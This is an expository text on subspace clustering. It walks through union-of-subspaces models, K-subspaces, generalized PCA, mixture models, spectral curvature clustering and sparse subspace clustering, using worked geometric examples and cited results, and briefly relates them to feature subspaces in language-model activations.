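# Sparse subspace clustering and union-of-subspaces models

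## What a union-of-subspaces model is

In a union-of-subspaces model, every point in a dataset lies on at least one of several subspaces, which are flat, low-dimensional sets such as lines, planes and their higher-dimensional analogues. Subspace clustering is the task of grouping the points by subspace when the analyst knows neither the subspaces nor which points belong to each. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) describes in detail the method of that name, which approaches this task by writing each point as a combination of a few of the others.

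Many of the standard examples come from computer vision. When a camera films a rigid object, the tracks of points on that object stay close to a low-dimensional subspace, and so do photographs of one face under changing light. Soltanolkotabi and Candès (2012), in *A Geometric Analysis of Subspace Clustering with Outliers*, add handwritten digits. Rotating, shifting, rescaling or thickening a digit moves its image around a curved set of about seven dimensions, which a flat subspace of twelve dimensions approximates well. They also mention newborn screening, where each disease makes a particular small set of blood measurements correlated. In each case a category (an object, a person, a digit, a disease) corresponds to a subspace, so finding the subspaces sorts the data by category without using labels.

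### A plane and a line

*Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)* (Vidal, Ma and Sastry, 2012) introduces the problem with a horizontal plane, x₃ = 0, and a vertical line, x₁ = x₂ = 0, which meet at the origin of three-dimensional space. We can place five points on the plane, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2 centred on the origin, and two points on the line, at heights √5 and −√5. The points look like a ring with an axle through it, but two of the most common tools in data analysis do not detect this structure at all.

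Principal component analysis (PCA) fits one subspace to all the points by minimising the sum of their squared distances from it. The seven points span all three dimensions, so no plane contains them. With these positions there is also no single best plane, because every plane through the origin leaves the same total squared distance, 10, including the plane that contains five of the points. Moving the two axle points further out breaks the tie, but the best plane is then a vertical one that contains the axle and cuts the ring at right angles. Moving them inwards makes x₃ = 0 the best plane, but projecting onto it reduces the axle to a single point.

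The other tool, k-means, divides the points into k clusters, each with a centre, to minimise the total squared distance from the points to their centres. Here the ring and the axle have the same centre, the origin, so the correct grouping gives a total of 30, the same as leaving all seven points in a single cluster. Putting two neighbouring ring points with the upper axle point, and the other four points together, lowers the total to about 21, so k-means splits both the ring and the axle.

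Other positions on the same plane and line would rarely help. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer point out in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) that k-means always produces convex clusters. With two centres, a flat boundary separates the clusters. If both axle points lie on one side of that boundary, so does the origin, which is between them. The ring surrounds the origin, so it cannot lie wholly on the other side. Closeness is the wrong cue here, because each axle point is at distance 3 from every ring point but about 4.5 from the other axle point. Elhamifar and Vidal object more generally that data in a subspace are often spread arbitrarily rather than around a centroid, so methods that rely on spatial proximity do not in general apply.

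### The problem stated exactly

The N data points are the columns of a matrix X with D rows, one per dimension of the data space. Under the model, the points lie on L subspaces S₁, …, S_L, of dimensions d₁, …, d_L. The task is to find, from X alone, the number L, the dimension of each subspace, a basis for each (a minimal set of vectors whose combinations fill it), and the assignment of points to subspaces. The numbering of the subspaces is arbitrary, so Wang, Wang and Singh (2016), in *Graph Connectivity in Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering*, count a solution as correct if it matches the truth after the subspaces are renumbered.

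The subspaces and the assignment of points to them are both unknown at the start, and each depends on the other. Vidal and colleagues describe this difficulty as "chicken-and-egg". If the assignment were known, running PCA on each group would give its subspace, and if the subspaces were known, each point could be assigned to the nearest one.

Some restrictions are necessary because the whole space, or a separate line through the origin for each point, would otherwise fit any data perfectly. Requiring each subspace's dimension to be smaller than D rules out the whole space, and requiring each subspace to contain more points than its dimension rules out the one-point lines. Even then, two planes also fit the ring and axle. One is x₃ = 0, with four of the ring points assigned to it, and the other is the vertical plane through the fifth ring point and both axle points.

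The problem with the vertical plane is that two of its three points lie on the same line through the origin. A condition called general position rules this out by requiring any d or fewer of the data points on a d-dimensional subspace to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the rest. Wang and colleagues prove that every finite dataset has at least one partition into subspaces with the points of each in general position, and they propose treating such a partition as the ground truth. Which partition counts as correct is therefore partly a convention for tiny or contrived datasets. This is mostly not a problem with real samples, because points from any continuous distribution on a subspace are in general position with probability one.

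### Linear and affine subspaces

The subspaces so far have all been linear, so they contain the origin and every linear combination of their points. Real data often lie on flat sets that miss the origin, which affine subspaces can describe. An affine subspace x₀ + S is a linear subspace S shifted by a fixed vector x₀. Li, You and Vidal (2018), in *On Geometric Analysis of Affine Sparse Subspace Clustering*, call S the direction subspace and define the dimension of the affine subspace as the dimension of S. Equivalently, an affine subspace is a set that contains every linear combination of its points whose coefficients sum to one. Linear subspaces all meet at the origin, but affine subspaces need not meet at all, as with two parallel lines.

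Ignoring the shift and treating affine data as linear adds one dimension to each subspace, and it can make different subspaces indistinguishable. Elhamifar and Vidal give the example of two vertical lines in the x–y plane, x = −1 and x = +1. The smallest linear subspace that contains either line is the whole plane, so no method can separate the lines once they are treated as linear subspaces.

Appending a 1 to every data point before treating the data as linear solves this problem. Li and colleagues show that this lifts an affine subspace of dimension d into a linear subspace of dimension d + 1 in D + 1 dimensions. In the example, points on the first line become (−1, y, 1) and points on the second become (1, y, 1). These span two different planes in three dimensions that share only the y direction.

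### How subspaces can lie relative to one another

The problem's difficulty depends a good deal on how the subspaces are arranged relative to one another. Researchers distinguish three arrangements, each less restrictive than the one before.

Subspaces are independent when their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they jointly span. The plane and line in the opening picture are independent, since 2 + 1 = 3. Subspaces are disjoint when every pair meets only at the origin. Two disjoint subspaces are always independent, and vice versa, but three disjoint subspaces may not be. For example, three different lines through the origin of a plane are disjoint, but their dimensions sum to 3 while they span only 2. Any point on the third line is then the sum of a point on the first and a point on the second. If the subspaces were independent, no nonzero point could be written as a combination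 of points from the other subspaces alone. Independence also limits how many subspaces a space can contain. At most three lines can be independent in three-dimensional space, while any number can be disjoint.

Subspaces are called intersecting when at least one pair shares a line or more. Any two different planes through the origin of three-dimensional space share a line, as do the lifted planes in the affine example. Wang and colleagues call this case overlapping. They exclude only pairs in which one subspace contains the other, where a point in the smaller subspace could equally belong to either.

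Principal angles give a finer description. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but its vectors must be perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. There are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV (the factors by which that matrix stretches or shrinks space along its main directions). One angle is zero for each dimension that the subspaces share, so two subspaces are disjoint exactly when their smallest principal angle is above zero. For the two lifted planes, the angles are 0° and 90°.

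The smallest angle is a crude summary. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share a single line and are otherwise perpendicular have a smallest angle of zero, and so do two identical ones. Soltanolkotabi and Candés therefore work with the subspace affinity, which takes all the angles into account:

aff(S, S′) = √(cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θ_d)

The affinity between two subspaces of dimension d ranges from 0, when they are perpendicular, to √d, when they are identical. The ten-dimensional pair with one shared line has affinity 1, well below the maximum of √10, or about 3.16, although the pair would seem impossible to separate if judged by the smallest angle alone. The lifted planes also have affinity 1, but their maximum is √2, or about 1.41.

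### The ℓ1 norm

The most direct way for sparse subspace clustering to find sparse combinations would be to minimise the number of nonzero coefficients, called the ℓ0 norm. This problem is NP-hard in general, so every known algorithm that solves all cases becomes impractically slow on some large problems. The usual substitute is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. It is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) presents convex relaxation of this kind as a general way to make intractable sparse problems solvable.

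The ℓ1 norm is the tightest convex substitute for the count of nonzero coefficients when each coefficient lies between −1 and 1. For a single coefficient t in that range, the count is 0 at t = 0 and 1 everywhere else, and |t| is the largest convex function that never rises above it. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm can set coefficients to zero where minimizing the sum of squares does not. Among all pairs (a, b) with a + 2b = 2, for example, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest sum of squares and (0, 1) has the smallest sum of absolute values. The second pair has a = 0 because b has the larger multiplier, so a smaller coefficient contributes the same amount to the total. Longer data vectors likewise need smaller coefficients, so minimizing the ℓ1 norm favors them, which is why analysts commonly rescale all points to unit length first.

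Bandeira and colleagues report an experiment on how often ℓ1 minimisation finds the sparsest solution, using random matrices and 100 unknown coefficients. They cover every combination of sparsity and number of equations, with 50 trials of each. As the number of equations passes a threshold that depends on the sparsity, ℓ1 minimisation changes abruptly from almost never recovering the true coefficients to almost always recovering them. This result does not carry over directly to subspace clustering, where the matrix is the data itself and its columns lie close together on shared subspaces.

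### Spectral clustering

The last step of the method turns pairwise connections into groups. It uses a similarity graph with one node per data point and a non-negative weight w_ij on the edge between points i and j. In sparse subspace clustering, an edge joins two points when one appears in the other's combination. The graph's Laplacian is the diagonal matrix of the nodes' total weights minus the matrix of the weights themselves. If each node i receives a number f_i, the Laplacian measures how much the numbers differ across edges, through the sum of w_ij(f_i − f_j)² over all pairs. That sum is zero when f is constant on each separate piece of the graph, and *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) proves that the Laplacian has the eigenvalue zero exactly as many times as the graph has pieces. The algorithm therefore computes the L eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues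 and makes them the columns of a table with N rows. Row i gives point i a new position in L dimensions, and k-means then clusters these positions. In the ideal case all points of one piece have the same position, so k-means, which fails when applied directly to the ring and axle, can easily separate the pieces. A few weak edges between pieces shift the positions only slightly, which is why Elhamifar and Vidal prefer this procedure to reading off the connected pieces.

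### Subspaces inside language models

Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, find a similar geometry in language models. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents many more features than it has dimensions, and each activation is a sum of the few features that are active. To recover these features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that reconstructs each activation as a sparse sum of learned directions. Each unit of the SAE has its own direction and is called a dictionary latent. A single direction suits a property that varies only in degree, but some properties need more dimensions. A multidimensional feature occupies a subspace of two or more dimensions and does not split into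 independent one-dimensional parts. The standard example is the day of the week, which some models arrange on a circle. An SAE can split such a feature across several latents, which researchers must then regroup. Subspace clustering instead looks for the subspaces directly in the raw activations, though a sum of several features need not lie in the subspace of any one of them.

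## Fitting subspaces directly: K-subspaces, polynomials, mixtures and curvature

Before sparse subspace clustering, researchers tried guessing the subspaces and correcting the guess, encoding all of them in a set of polynomials, modelling the data as a mixture of flattened Gaussians, and testing small groups of points for flatness. All of these can work, but most need the analyst to supply the number of subspaces L and their dimensions d.

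### K-subspaces

K-subspaces is k-means with a subspace in place of each cluster's centre. Mangasarian and Bradley (1998), in *k-Plane Clustering*, proposed an early version for planes. Let C_k be the set of points currently assigned to subspace k, and let the columns of U_k be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. In the form that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering*, analyse, the method minimises

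Σₖ Σ_{i ∈ C_k} ‖x_i − U_k U_kᵀ x_i‖²

Here U_k U_kᵀ x_i is the point of subspace k nearest to x_i, so the sum is the total squared distance from the points to their subspaces.

The algorithm alternates between running PCA on each current group and moving each point to the nearest of the resulting subspaces. Neither step can increase the total, and there are only finitely many ways to divide N points into groups, so the algorithm eventually settles, though possibly on a wrong answer.

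The ring and axle example shows how. Suppose we look for one plane and one line, starting with the vertical plane through the axle and one ring point, and the horizontal line at right angles to that plane. The axle points and the chosen ring point lie exactly on the plane. The two ring points furthest from the chosen one are 1.18 from the plane and 1.62 from the line, so they join the plane's group. The remaining two are 0.62 from the line and 1.90 from the plane, so they join the line's group. Both groups are symmetric about the starting plane, and running PCA on them returns the same plane and line, so the groups stop changing. The total squared distance stays at about 3.5, although the correct grouping would bring it to zero.

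This is common in practice. Vidal and colleagues ran K-subspaces from a single random start on points from several planes in three dimensions and found an average error above zero even without noise. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the smallest total.

Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that if the initial assignment is close enough to the truth, K-subspaces finds the exact clustering with high probability, in a number of passes that grows only like log log N. The initial assignment can get a constant fraction of the points wrong. The proof assumes noiseless points drawn at random from subspaces that may intersect but are not too closely aligned, with groups of comparable size and subspaces of comparable dimension. To get the initial assignment, they join every pair of points whose inner product is large in absolute value and apply spectral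 clustering to the resulting graph. Comparing all pairs gives up some of the main advantage of K-subspaces, which is that one pass takes time proportional to N.

The standard algorithm needs both L and the dimension of each subspace. Minimizing its objective cannot determine the dimensions, because adding a dimension to a fitted subspace never increases its distance from any point. Wang, Liu and colleagues instead estimate each dimension by measuring how much the group spreads along its successive principal directions and keeping those before the largest drop. This requires only an upper bound on the dimensions.

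### Generalized PCA

Generalized PCA needs no starting guess. It relies on the fact that a product is zero wherever any of its factors is zero. The lines y = 0 and y = x, taken together, are the solutions of

p(x, y) = y(y − x) = y² − xy = 0

Every data point satisfies this equation, whichever line it lies on, so we can look for p before knowing the assignment.

We can find p by requiring the general polynomial of degree two, c₁x² + c₂xy + c₃y², to vanish at the data points. This condition is quadratic in the coordinates but linear in the unknown coefficients. The point (1, 0) gives c₁ = 0, and the point (1, 1) gives c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0. Up to scale, the only solution is (c₁, c₂, c₃) = (0, −1, 1), which gives p.

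The gradient of p, (−y, 2y − x), then gives the lines, because at any point on them where it is not zero, it is perpendicular to the line through that point. At (1, 0) it is (0, −1), a normal to y = 0. At (1, 1) it is (−1, 1), a normal to y = x, so one point on each line is enough to find both. To find such points without labels, Vidal and colleagues pick a data point that appears to lie very near one of the subspaces, compute its normal, and divide out the matching factor. Dividing y² − xy by y leaves y − x, which vanishes only on the other line, and the search continues there. At the origin, where the lines cross, the gradient is (0, 0) and gives no direction. Near a crossing it is small and sensitive to noise, so the selection rule avoids such points.

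A subspace with fewer than D − 1 dimensions has several independent normals, so describing it takes several polynomials. For the seven points of the ring and axle, the quadratics that vanish are exactly the combinations of x₁x₃ and x₂x₃. At an axle point, their gradients are along x₁ and x₂, which gives two independent normals in three dimensions, so the subspace is a line. At a ring point, both gradients are along x₃, so the subspace is a plane. The basic algorithm must therefore be given L, which fixes the degree of the polynomials, but it can compute the dimensions.

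When L is unknown, one can raise the degree until some polynomial fits, but this can stop too early if the subspaces have different dimensions. For example, two lines and a plane in three dimensions already satisfy a quadratic, because a second plane contains both lines. Vidal and colleagues handle this by running the procedure again inside each subspace they find, which splits the second plane into the two lines.

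The size of the polynomials is a more serious problem. A polynomial in D variables whose terms all have degree L has C(L + D − 1, L) coefficients, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two lines in the plane need C(3, 2) = 3 coefficients, but ten subspaces in 50 dimensions need C(59, 10), or about 6.3 × 10¹⁰. The algorithm turns each data point into a column with that many entries, which would take about 500 gigabytes per point at eight bytes an entry.

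Projecting the data first can greatly reduce the count. Vidal and colleagues show that if the largest subspace has dimension d, almost any linear projection to d + 1 dimensions preserves the number of subspaces and their dimensions. If none of the ten subspaces has more than three dimensions, we can project to four, and the count falls to C(13, 10) = 286. If the largest has nine, we must project to ten, and the count is still 92,378. We also need to know the largest dimension in advance, and it is unclear which projection to prefer when the data are noisy.

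Noise causes trouble even in low dimensions. No polynomial vanishes exactly on noisy data, so the analyst must decide how close to zero its values have to be, which affects the estimated dimensions. The least-squares fit also gives points unequal influence. For hyperplanes (subspaces of dimension D − 1), it minimises the squared product of each point's distances to all L of them, so a point far from the other hyperplanes has more influence than a point near a crossing. In the tests on planes published with the method, the error rises quickly with L. The best results came from using the polynomial answer as a starting point for K-subspaces or for the mixture model described next, which cut the errors of those methods to roughly 35–50% of their level with random starts.

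### Mixtures of probabilistic PCA and factor analysers

K-subspaces gives each point wholly to one subspace. A mixture model specifies a random process that could have produced the data, and from it computes the probability that each component produced each point. Component k, which has probability π_k, generates a point as

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

The vector z holds d independent standard normal variables, the D × d matrix W_k maps them into a d-dimensional subspace, μ_k is the component's mean, and ε is noise. *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers* (Tipping and Bishop, 1999) gives the noise in component k the same variance σ_k² in every direction. *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (Ghahramani and Hinton, 1996) allows each coordinate its own noise variance, which suits measurements of unequal quality. In both models, each component is a Gaussian cloud that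 extends along d directions and is thin in the others if the noise is small. Interpretability researchers have fitted mixtures of factor analysers to language-model activations.

The probability that component k generated point x_i is called its responsibility for that point:

r_ik = π_k p(x_i | k) / Σⱼ π_j p(x_i | j)

Training uses expectation–maximisation (EM), which resembles K-subspaces with fractional assignments. It alternates between computing the responsibilities from the current parameters and updating the parameters with each point weighted by its responsibility. For probabilistic PCA, π_k becomes the average responsibility and μ_k the weighted mean of the points. The top d eigenvectors of the weighted covariance matrix give the subspace, and the average of the discarded eigenvalues gives σ_k². Repeating these steps leads to a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the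 global one, so the result depends on initialisation about as much as it does for K-subspaces.

The mean allows a flat set to miss the origin and also gives each component a location, because the Gaussian density falls off along the subspace as well as away from it. Tipping and Bishop show this by splitting the squared distance that determines a point's density into two parts, one for its position within the subspace and one for its squared distance from the subspace divided by σ_k².

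For example, take two horizontal lines in the plane, y = 0 with its component centred at (0, 0), and y = 0.3 with its component centred at (10, 0.3). Both components have standard deviation 1 along the line and 0.1 across it. The point (10, 0) lies on the first line, so a rule based only on distance to the line would assign it to that line. But the point is ten standard deviations from the first mean and only three from the second, so with equal π_k, the second component gets almost all the responsibility.

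A mean without a density does not have this effect. Tipping and Bishop fitted a mixture of twelve two-dimensional components to points on a hemisphere, and compared it with an algorithm that also has means but assigns points by reconstruction error alone. That algorithm's groups were made of patches from different parts of the surface, while the mixture's groups were more compact. Compactness helps when approximating a curved surface with local flat pieces, but it can be a disadvantage under a pure union-of-subspaces model. A mixture with a spare component will readily fit separate components to two distant clumps of points on one line, even though both clumps belong to the same subspace.

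The model has few parameters compared with the polynomial one. For ten components with d = 3 in 50 dimensions, factor analysers with shared noise variances need 1,550 covariance parameters, while unrestricted Gaussians need 12,750. The analyst must still choose L and d. Because the model gives a proper probability density, Ghahramani and Hinton suggest fitting several values and comparing the likelihood of held-out data. Ghahramani and Beal infer both the number of components and the dimension of each in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*. Apart from poor starts, the main weakness is the Gaussian assumption, since data may be distributed differently within a subspace. Perfectly noiseless data also cause a problem, because the density is undefined when σ_k² reaches zero.

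### Spectral curvature clustering

A line passes through any two points, so testing whether points are collinear requires at least three. In general, any d + 1 points lie on some d-dimensional affine subspace, so a test for flatness needs at least d + 2. Chen and Lerman (2008) base their method on this test in *Spectral Curvature Clustering (SCC)*, building on a framework that Govindu proposed in 2005.

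The d + 2 points are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle when d = 1 and a tetrahedron when d = 2. Its volume is zero exactly when the points lie on a common d-dimensional affine subspace. Chen and Lerman normalise the volume at each corner by the lengths of the edges that meet there, which for a triangle gives the sine of the angle. The polar curvature c is the largest distance between any two of the points, multiplied by the square root of the sum of these squared values. Three points on a line have c = 0, and an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 has c = 1.5. The formula exp(−c²/2σ²), where σ is now a tuning parameter, converts curvature into a score between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.5, the collinear points score 1 and the triangle scores about 0.01.

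Spectral clustering needs a weight for each pair of points, but these scores are for groups of d + 2 points. To get the weight between points i and j, the method takes every ordered choice of d + 1 data points, multiplies their score with i by their score with j, and adds up the products. Two points therefore have a large weight when many of the same groups of d + 1 points form a nearly flat set with each of them, even if the two points are far apart. *Foundations of a Multi-way Spectral Clustering Framework for Hybrid Linear Modeling* (Chen and Lerman, 2008) proves that the full version of the method separates the clusters well with high probability when each cluster is flat enough and the clusters interact little enough.

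The full version is rarely feasible because it computes about N^(d+2) scores, which is more than 7 × 10¹⁴ for 300 points and d = 4. The practical algorithm draws a small sample of groups of d + 1 points, by default 100 for each subspace, and scores every remaining point against each group. However, most random groups mix points from several subspaces and provide little information. With L subspaces of equal size, the chance that all d + 1 points come from the same one is about 1 in L^d. For ten four-dimensional subspaces this is 1 in 10,000, so the default sample of 1,000 groups would probably contain no group drawn from a single subspace.

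Chen and Lerman therefore sample repeatedly. They cluster the data with the first sample, draw new groups from within those clusters, and cluster again. In their tests with three subspaces, the fitting error fell below the noise level after a few rounds. With a single uniform sample, the error stayed well above the noise level for d above 2, even with 100 groups per data point. The first round still has to find some structure to build on. When that would take an unrealistically large sample, they suggest starting from the output of another algorithm, such as K-subspaces.

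The method needs L and d, and its standard form assumes that all subspaces have the same dimension. For mixed dimensions, using the largest dimension throughout worked well in the reported tests. Points near an intersection remain difficult because the curvature is proportional to the diameter of the group of points, so a tight group has low curvature even when its points come from different subspaces.

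### The four methods on the same data

Chen and Lerman also compared all four approaches on synthetic data, giving each the correct L and d. They drew 100 points from each subspace, added 5% Gaussian noise, and repeated every experiment 500 times. They gave K-subspaces and the mixture of probabilistic PCA ten random starts each. The table gives the average share of misclassified points for three three-dimensional subspaces in four dimensions.

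| Method | Linear subspaces | Affine subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| K-subspaces | 16.3% | 49.2% |
| Mixture of probabilistic PCA | 16.8% | 49.6% |
| Generalized PCA | 32.5% | 25.2% |
| Spectral curvature clustering | 18.2% | 2.0% |

On the linear subspaces, three of the methods perform about equally well and generalized PCA does much worse. Much of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, because any two of these subspaces share a plane, and with noise a point near that plane could belong to either.

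The affine case should be easier, because the program that generated the data was designed to keep the clusters from intersecting. Yet K-subspaces and the mixture put about half the points in the wrong cluster. Their fitted subspaces were also about twice as far from the data as those of spectral curvature clustering, which means that ten random starts had missed much better fits. For the mixture at least, the model did not cause the failure, since it can represent shifted subspaces. The designers of spectral curvature clustering chose these tests, but the method also did well on real video. *Motion Segmentation by SCC on the Hopkins 155 Database* (Chen and Lerman, 2009) reported lower error for it than for competing methods of the time.

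None of these error rates includes the added error from guessing L or d wrongly. Elhamifar and Vidal list the need to specify both numbers among the main drawbacks of K-subspaces, the mixture models and spectral curvature clustering, and they designed sparse subspace clustering so that the analyst does not have to supply the dimensions.

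## Self-expression: writing each point as a sparse combination of the others

Elhamifar and Vidal introduced sparse subspace clustering in 2009 and developed it further in their later paper. It relies on self-expression, which means writing each data point as a linear combination of the others. A point in a d-dimensional subspace needs at most d other points from that subspace, provided that the remaining points there span it. If every point's combination uses only points from its own subspace, the analyst can group the points before fitting any subspace.

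The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each point x_i, find the vector of coefficients c_i with the smallest ℓ1 norm such that x_i = Xc_i and c_ii = 0.
2. Divide each c_i by its largest absolute entry.
3. Make these vectors the columns of an N × N matrix C, and build a similarity graph with weights W = |C| + |C|ᵀ, where |C| contains the absolute values of the coefficients.
4. Apply spectral clustering to the graph.

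A version for noisy data allows some error in the equation in step 1.

### Choosing the coefficients

A small example, adapted from one of Elhamifar and Vidal's, uses three lines through the origin of the plane, at −60°, 0° and 60°. Each line contains two points of length 1, v and −v, so the six points are the corners of a regular hexagon.

The condition c_ii = 0 excludes each point from its own combination. Without it, every point could be written as 1 times itself, and the absolute values of its coefficients would sum to 1. No other combination of unit-length points could have a smaller sum, because the length of a combination is never more than the sum of its absolute coefficients. The graph could then have no edges between different points.

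With the condition in place, (1, 0) still equals −1 × (−1, 0), a multiple of its partner on the same line, and the coefficients have ℓ1 norm 1. It also equals (1/2, √3/2) + (1/2, −√3/2), a sum of points from the other two lines, but those coefficients have ℓ1 norm 2, so ℓ1 minimisation selects the partner. By symmetry, the same happens at every corner of the hexagon, so all six points get a subspace-preserving representation, meaning a self-expression that uses only points from the same subspace.

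If the outer lines were at angles ±θ instead, writing the point as a combination of points on them would give coefficients with an ℓ1 norm of 1/cos θ. This is always more than 1, the norm for the correct choice, but at 10° it is only 1.015, so the difference is very small.

Minimising the sum of squared coefficients instead would give (−1, 0) a coefficient of −1/2 and the four points on the other lines coefficients of 1/4 or −1/4. This lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 1/2, but half of the vector (1, 0) comes from points on the wrong lines.

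Sparsity also helps more generally because it favors combinations of points from the same subspace. A subspace usually contains more points than it has dimensions, so each point has infinitely many exact self-expressions. Any d other points in general position on its own d-dimensional subspace are enough to express it. A combination that includes points from other subspaces must also cancel the directions that lead out of the subspace, which usually takes more points.

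The correct choice also depends on the usual rescaling of points to unit length. If the partner of (1, 0) were at (−0.4, 0), its coefficient would be −2.5, and points on the other two lines would give a combination with a smaller ℓ1 norm.

### From coefficients to clusters

Step 2 deals with a related problem in the graph by making the largest coefficient of every point 1 in absolute value. Without this step, if (1, 0) moved to (10, 0), its coefficient for (−1, 0) would be −10, while the coefficient in the other direction would be −0.1. Spectral clustering prioritizes strong edges, so points with large coefficients would have too much influence.

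Step 3 takes absolute values because a negative coefficient indicates a shared subspace just as a positive one does. All the coefficients in the hexagon are −1, for example. The step adds the transpose because one point's representation can use another point without the reverse being true. Suppose a line contains points at distances 1, 2 and 5 from the origin, all on the same side. The representations of the first two use the third, because a longer vector needs a smaller coefficient, but the representation of the third uses only the second. Spectral clustering needs a single weight for each pair, and the sum joins two points if either one's representation uses the other. Elhamifar and Vidal considered requiring C to be symmetric from the start, but this makes the optimisation harder and in practice works no better.

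Step 4 uses a normalised Laplacian, which is the identity minus the matrix with entries w_ij/√(g_i g_j), where g_i is the total weight of the edges at point i. Its eigenvectors give each point a position, as before, but points in the same piece of the graph can now lie at different distances from the origin, depending on their total weights. The algorithm therefore rescales all positions to unit length before running k-means.

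### Counting the clusters

The eigenvalues of the Laplacian can also give the number of clusters. In the hexagon, W connects each point only to its partner, with weight 2. The normalised Laplacian then has eigenvalues 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, with one zero for each of the three lines.

A few false edges are enough to connect the graph's separate components, and then only one Laplacian eigenvalue is exactly zero. The usual remedy, which Soltanolkotabi and Candès include in their algorithm, is to sort the eigenvalues and count those before the largest gap. If three small eigenvalues come before a large jump, the estimated number of subspaces is three.

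The estimate of the number of clusters can be wrong even when the clustering is good. The least-squares coefficients for the hexagon give a graph in which edges between partners are twice as strong as the other edges. Its eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 4/3, 4/3, 4/3. The largest gap comes after the first eigenvalue, so the estimate is one cluster. But if the analyst supplies L = 3, spectral clustering on the same graph recovers the three lines exactly.

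Noise also creates false edges, and von Luxburg warns that the gap becomes less informative as clusters get noisier or overlap more. The estimate of L can be too high if the points of one subspace fall into several disconnected pieces. Elhamifar and Vidal call the estimate "often unreliable" with noise, and gave every method the true number of clusters in their tests on real data. In practice, L usually has to be obtained another way.

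### Comparison with nearest-neighbour graphs

A simpler graph would join each point to its nearest neighbours. A fair test of this graph should compare points by direction, since direction is what matters on a linear subspace. With ordinary distance, the graph fails completely on the hexagon, because the two points nearest to (1, 0) are on the other lines and its partner is the furthest point of all.

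Heckel and Bölcskei (2013), in *Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding*, measure closeness by angle and treat v and −v as the same direction. They join each point to a fixed number of its closest neighbours and then apply spectral clustering. This handles the hexagon correctly and takes much less computation than solving an optimisation problem for every point. However, the analyst has to choose the number of neighbours, and too few can split a subspace while too many create false edges.

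Near the intersection of two subspaces, a point's nearest neighbour can lie in the wrong subspace. Suppose a horizontal and a vertical plane share a line, and we measure angles within each plane from that line. The horizontal plane contains unit vectors at −10°, 20° and 50°, and the vertical plane contains unit vectors at 10° and 100°. The horizontal point at 20° is 30° from both of its companions but about 22° from the vertical point at 10°, so its nearest neighbour is in the vertical plane.

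ℓ1 minimisation avoids the mistake here. The two horizontal companions reproduce the 20° point at a cost of 1/cos 30°, or about 1.15. The vertical point at 10° sticks out of the horizontal plane, so a combination that uses it must also use the 100° point to cancel its height. Replacing the companion at −10° with these two raises the cost to about 1.20.

This advantage depends on where the vertical points are. If there were another at −10°, it would cancel the height of the 10° point with a much smaller coefficient. A mixed combination would then have an ℓ1 norm of about 1.11, and ℓ1 minimisation would wrongly select it too.

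Nearest neighbours can also work on intersecting subspaces. Heckel and Bölcskei prove that, for points drawn at random, the nearest-neighbour graph has no false edges with high probability if every pair of subspaces has an affinity of at most √d/(15 log N) and the number of neighbours is not too large. This bound is very conservative. With 400 points, two subspaces that share even one line can satisfy it only if their dimension d is above 8,000. In a simulation with 400 points on two ten-dimensional subspaces, the clustering error stayed near zero until the intersection became fairly large, and sparse subspace clustering did only slightly better.

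The difference is larger on photographs of faces. Elhamifar and Vidal found that many of these images have close neighbours that show a different person. The angle-based method misclassified 12.4% of images when there were two people and 39.8% when there were ten, while sparse subspace clustering misclassified 1.9% and 10.9%. Removing the two strongest principal components beforehand reduced the angle-based method's errors to 8.1% and 17.9%.

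On handwritten 2s, 4s and 8s, sparse subspace clustering was better with fewer than about 80 images of each digit, and the angle-based method was better with more. Even with few images, the angle-based graph scored better on a measure of false connections, although it led to worse clusters. So a good clustering needs a graph that keeps each group connected as well as one that avoids false connections.

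### Independent subspaces

Elhamifar and Vidal prove that if the subspaces are independent and, for every data point, the other points on its subspace still span that subspace, then every solution of the ℓ1 problem is subspace-preserving, meaning that it represents each point using only points from the same subspace. This holds however the points are distributed and however small the angles between the subspaces.

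To prove this, suppose the optimal combination for a point x in S₁ also uses points from other subspaces, and let z be their total contribution. Then z equals x minus the contribution from S₁, so z lies in S₁. It also lies in the span of the other subspaces. Because the subspaces are independent, S₁ and this span share only the origin, so z = 0. We can therefore delete the outside points and still obtain x with a strictly lower objective value, which contradicts the assumption that the combination was optimal.

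The ring and axle from the opening example meet these conditions. Each axle point is expressed using the other, and each ring point using the two ring points most nearly opposite it, with coefficients of about −0.62. The graph therefore joins the ring points in a five-pointed star and the axle points in a separate pair, which is the correct grouping. If we removed one axle point, the other would have no exact self-expression. This is why the other points in a subspace must still span it when any one point is left out.

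The proof hardly uses the ℓ1 norm, since it needs only a penalty that falls when we delete unnecessary coefficients. *Is an Affine Constraint Needed for Affine Subspace Clustering?* (You, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a class of penalties for which the theorem holds, including the sum of squares. The theorem is therefore not an argument for sparsity in particular. The three lines in the plane are a better argument, because they are not independent and ℓ1 minimisation still separates them, while least squares mixes them. Soltanolkotabi and Candès extend the guarantees for ℓ1 minimisation beyond independence, even to some intersecting subspaces.

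### The affine version

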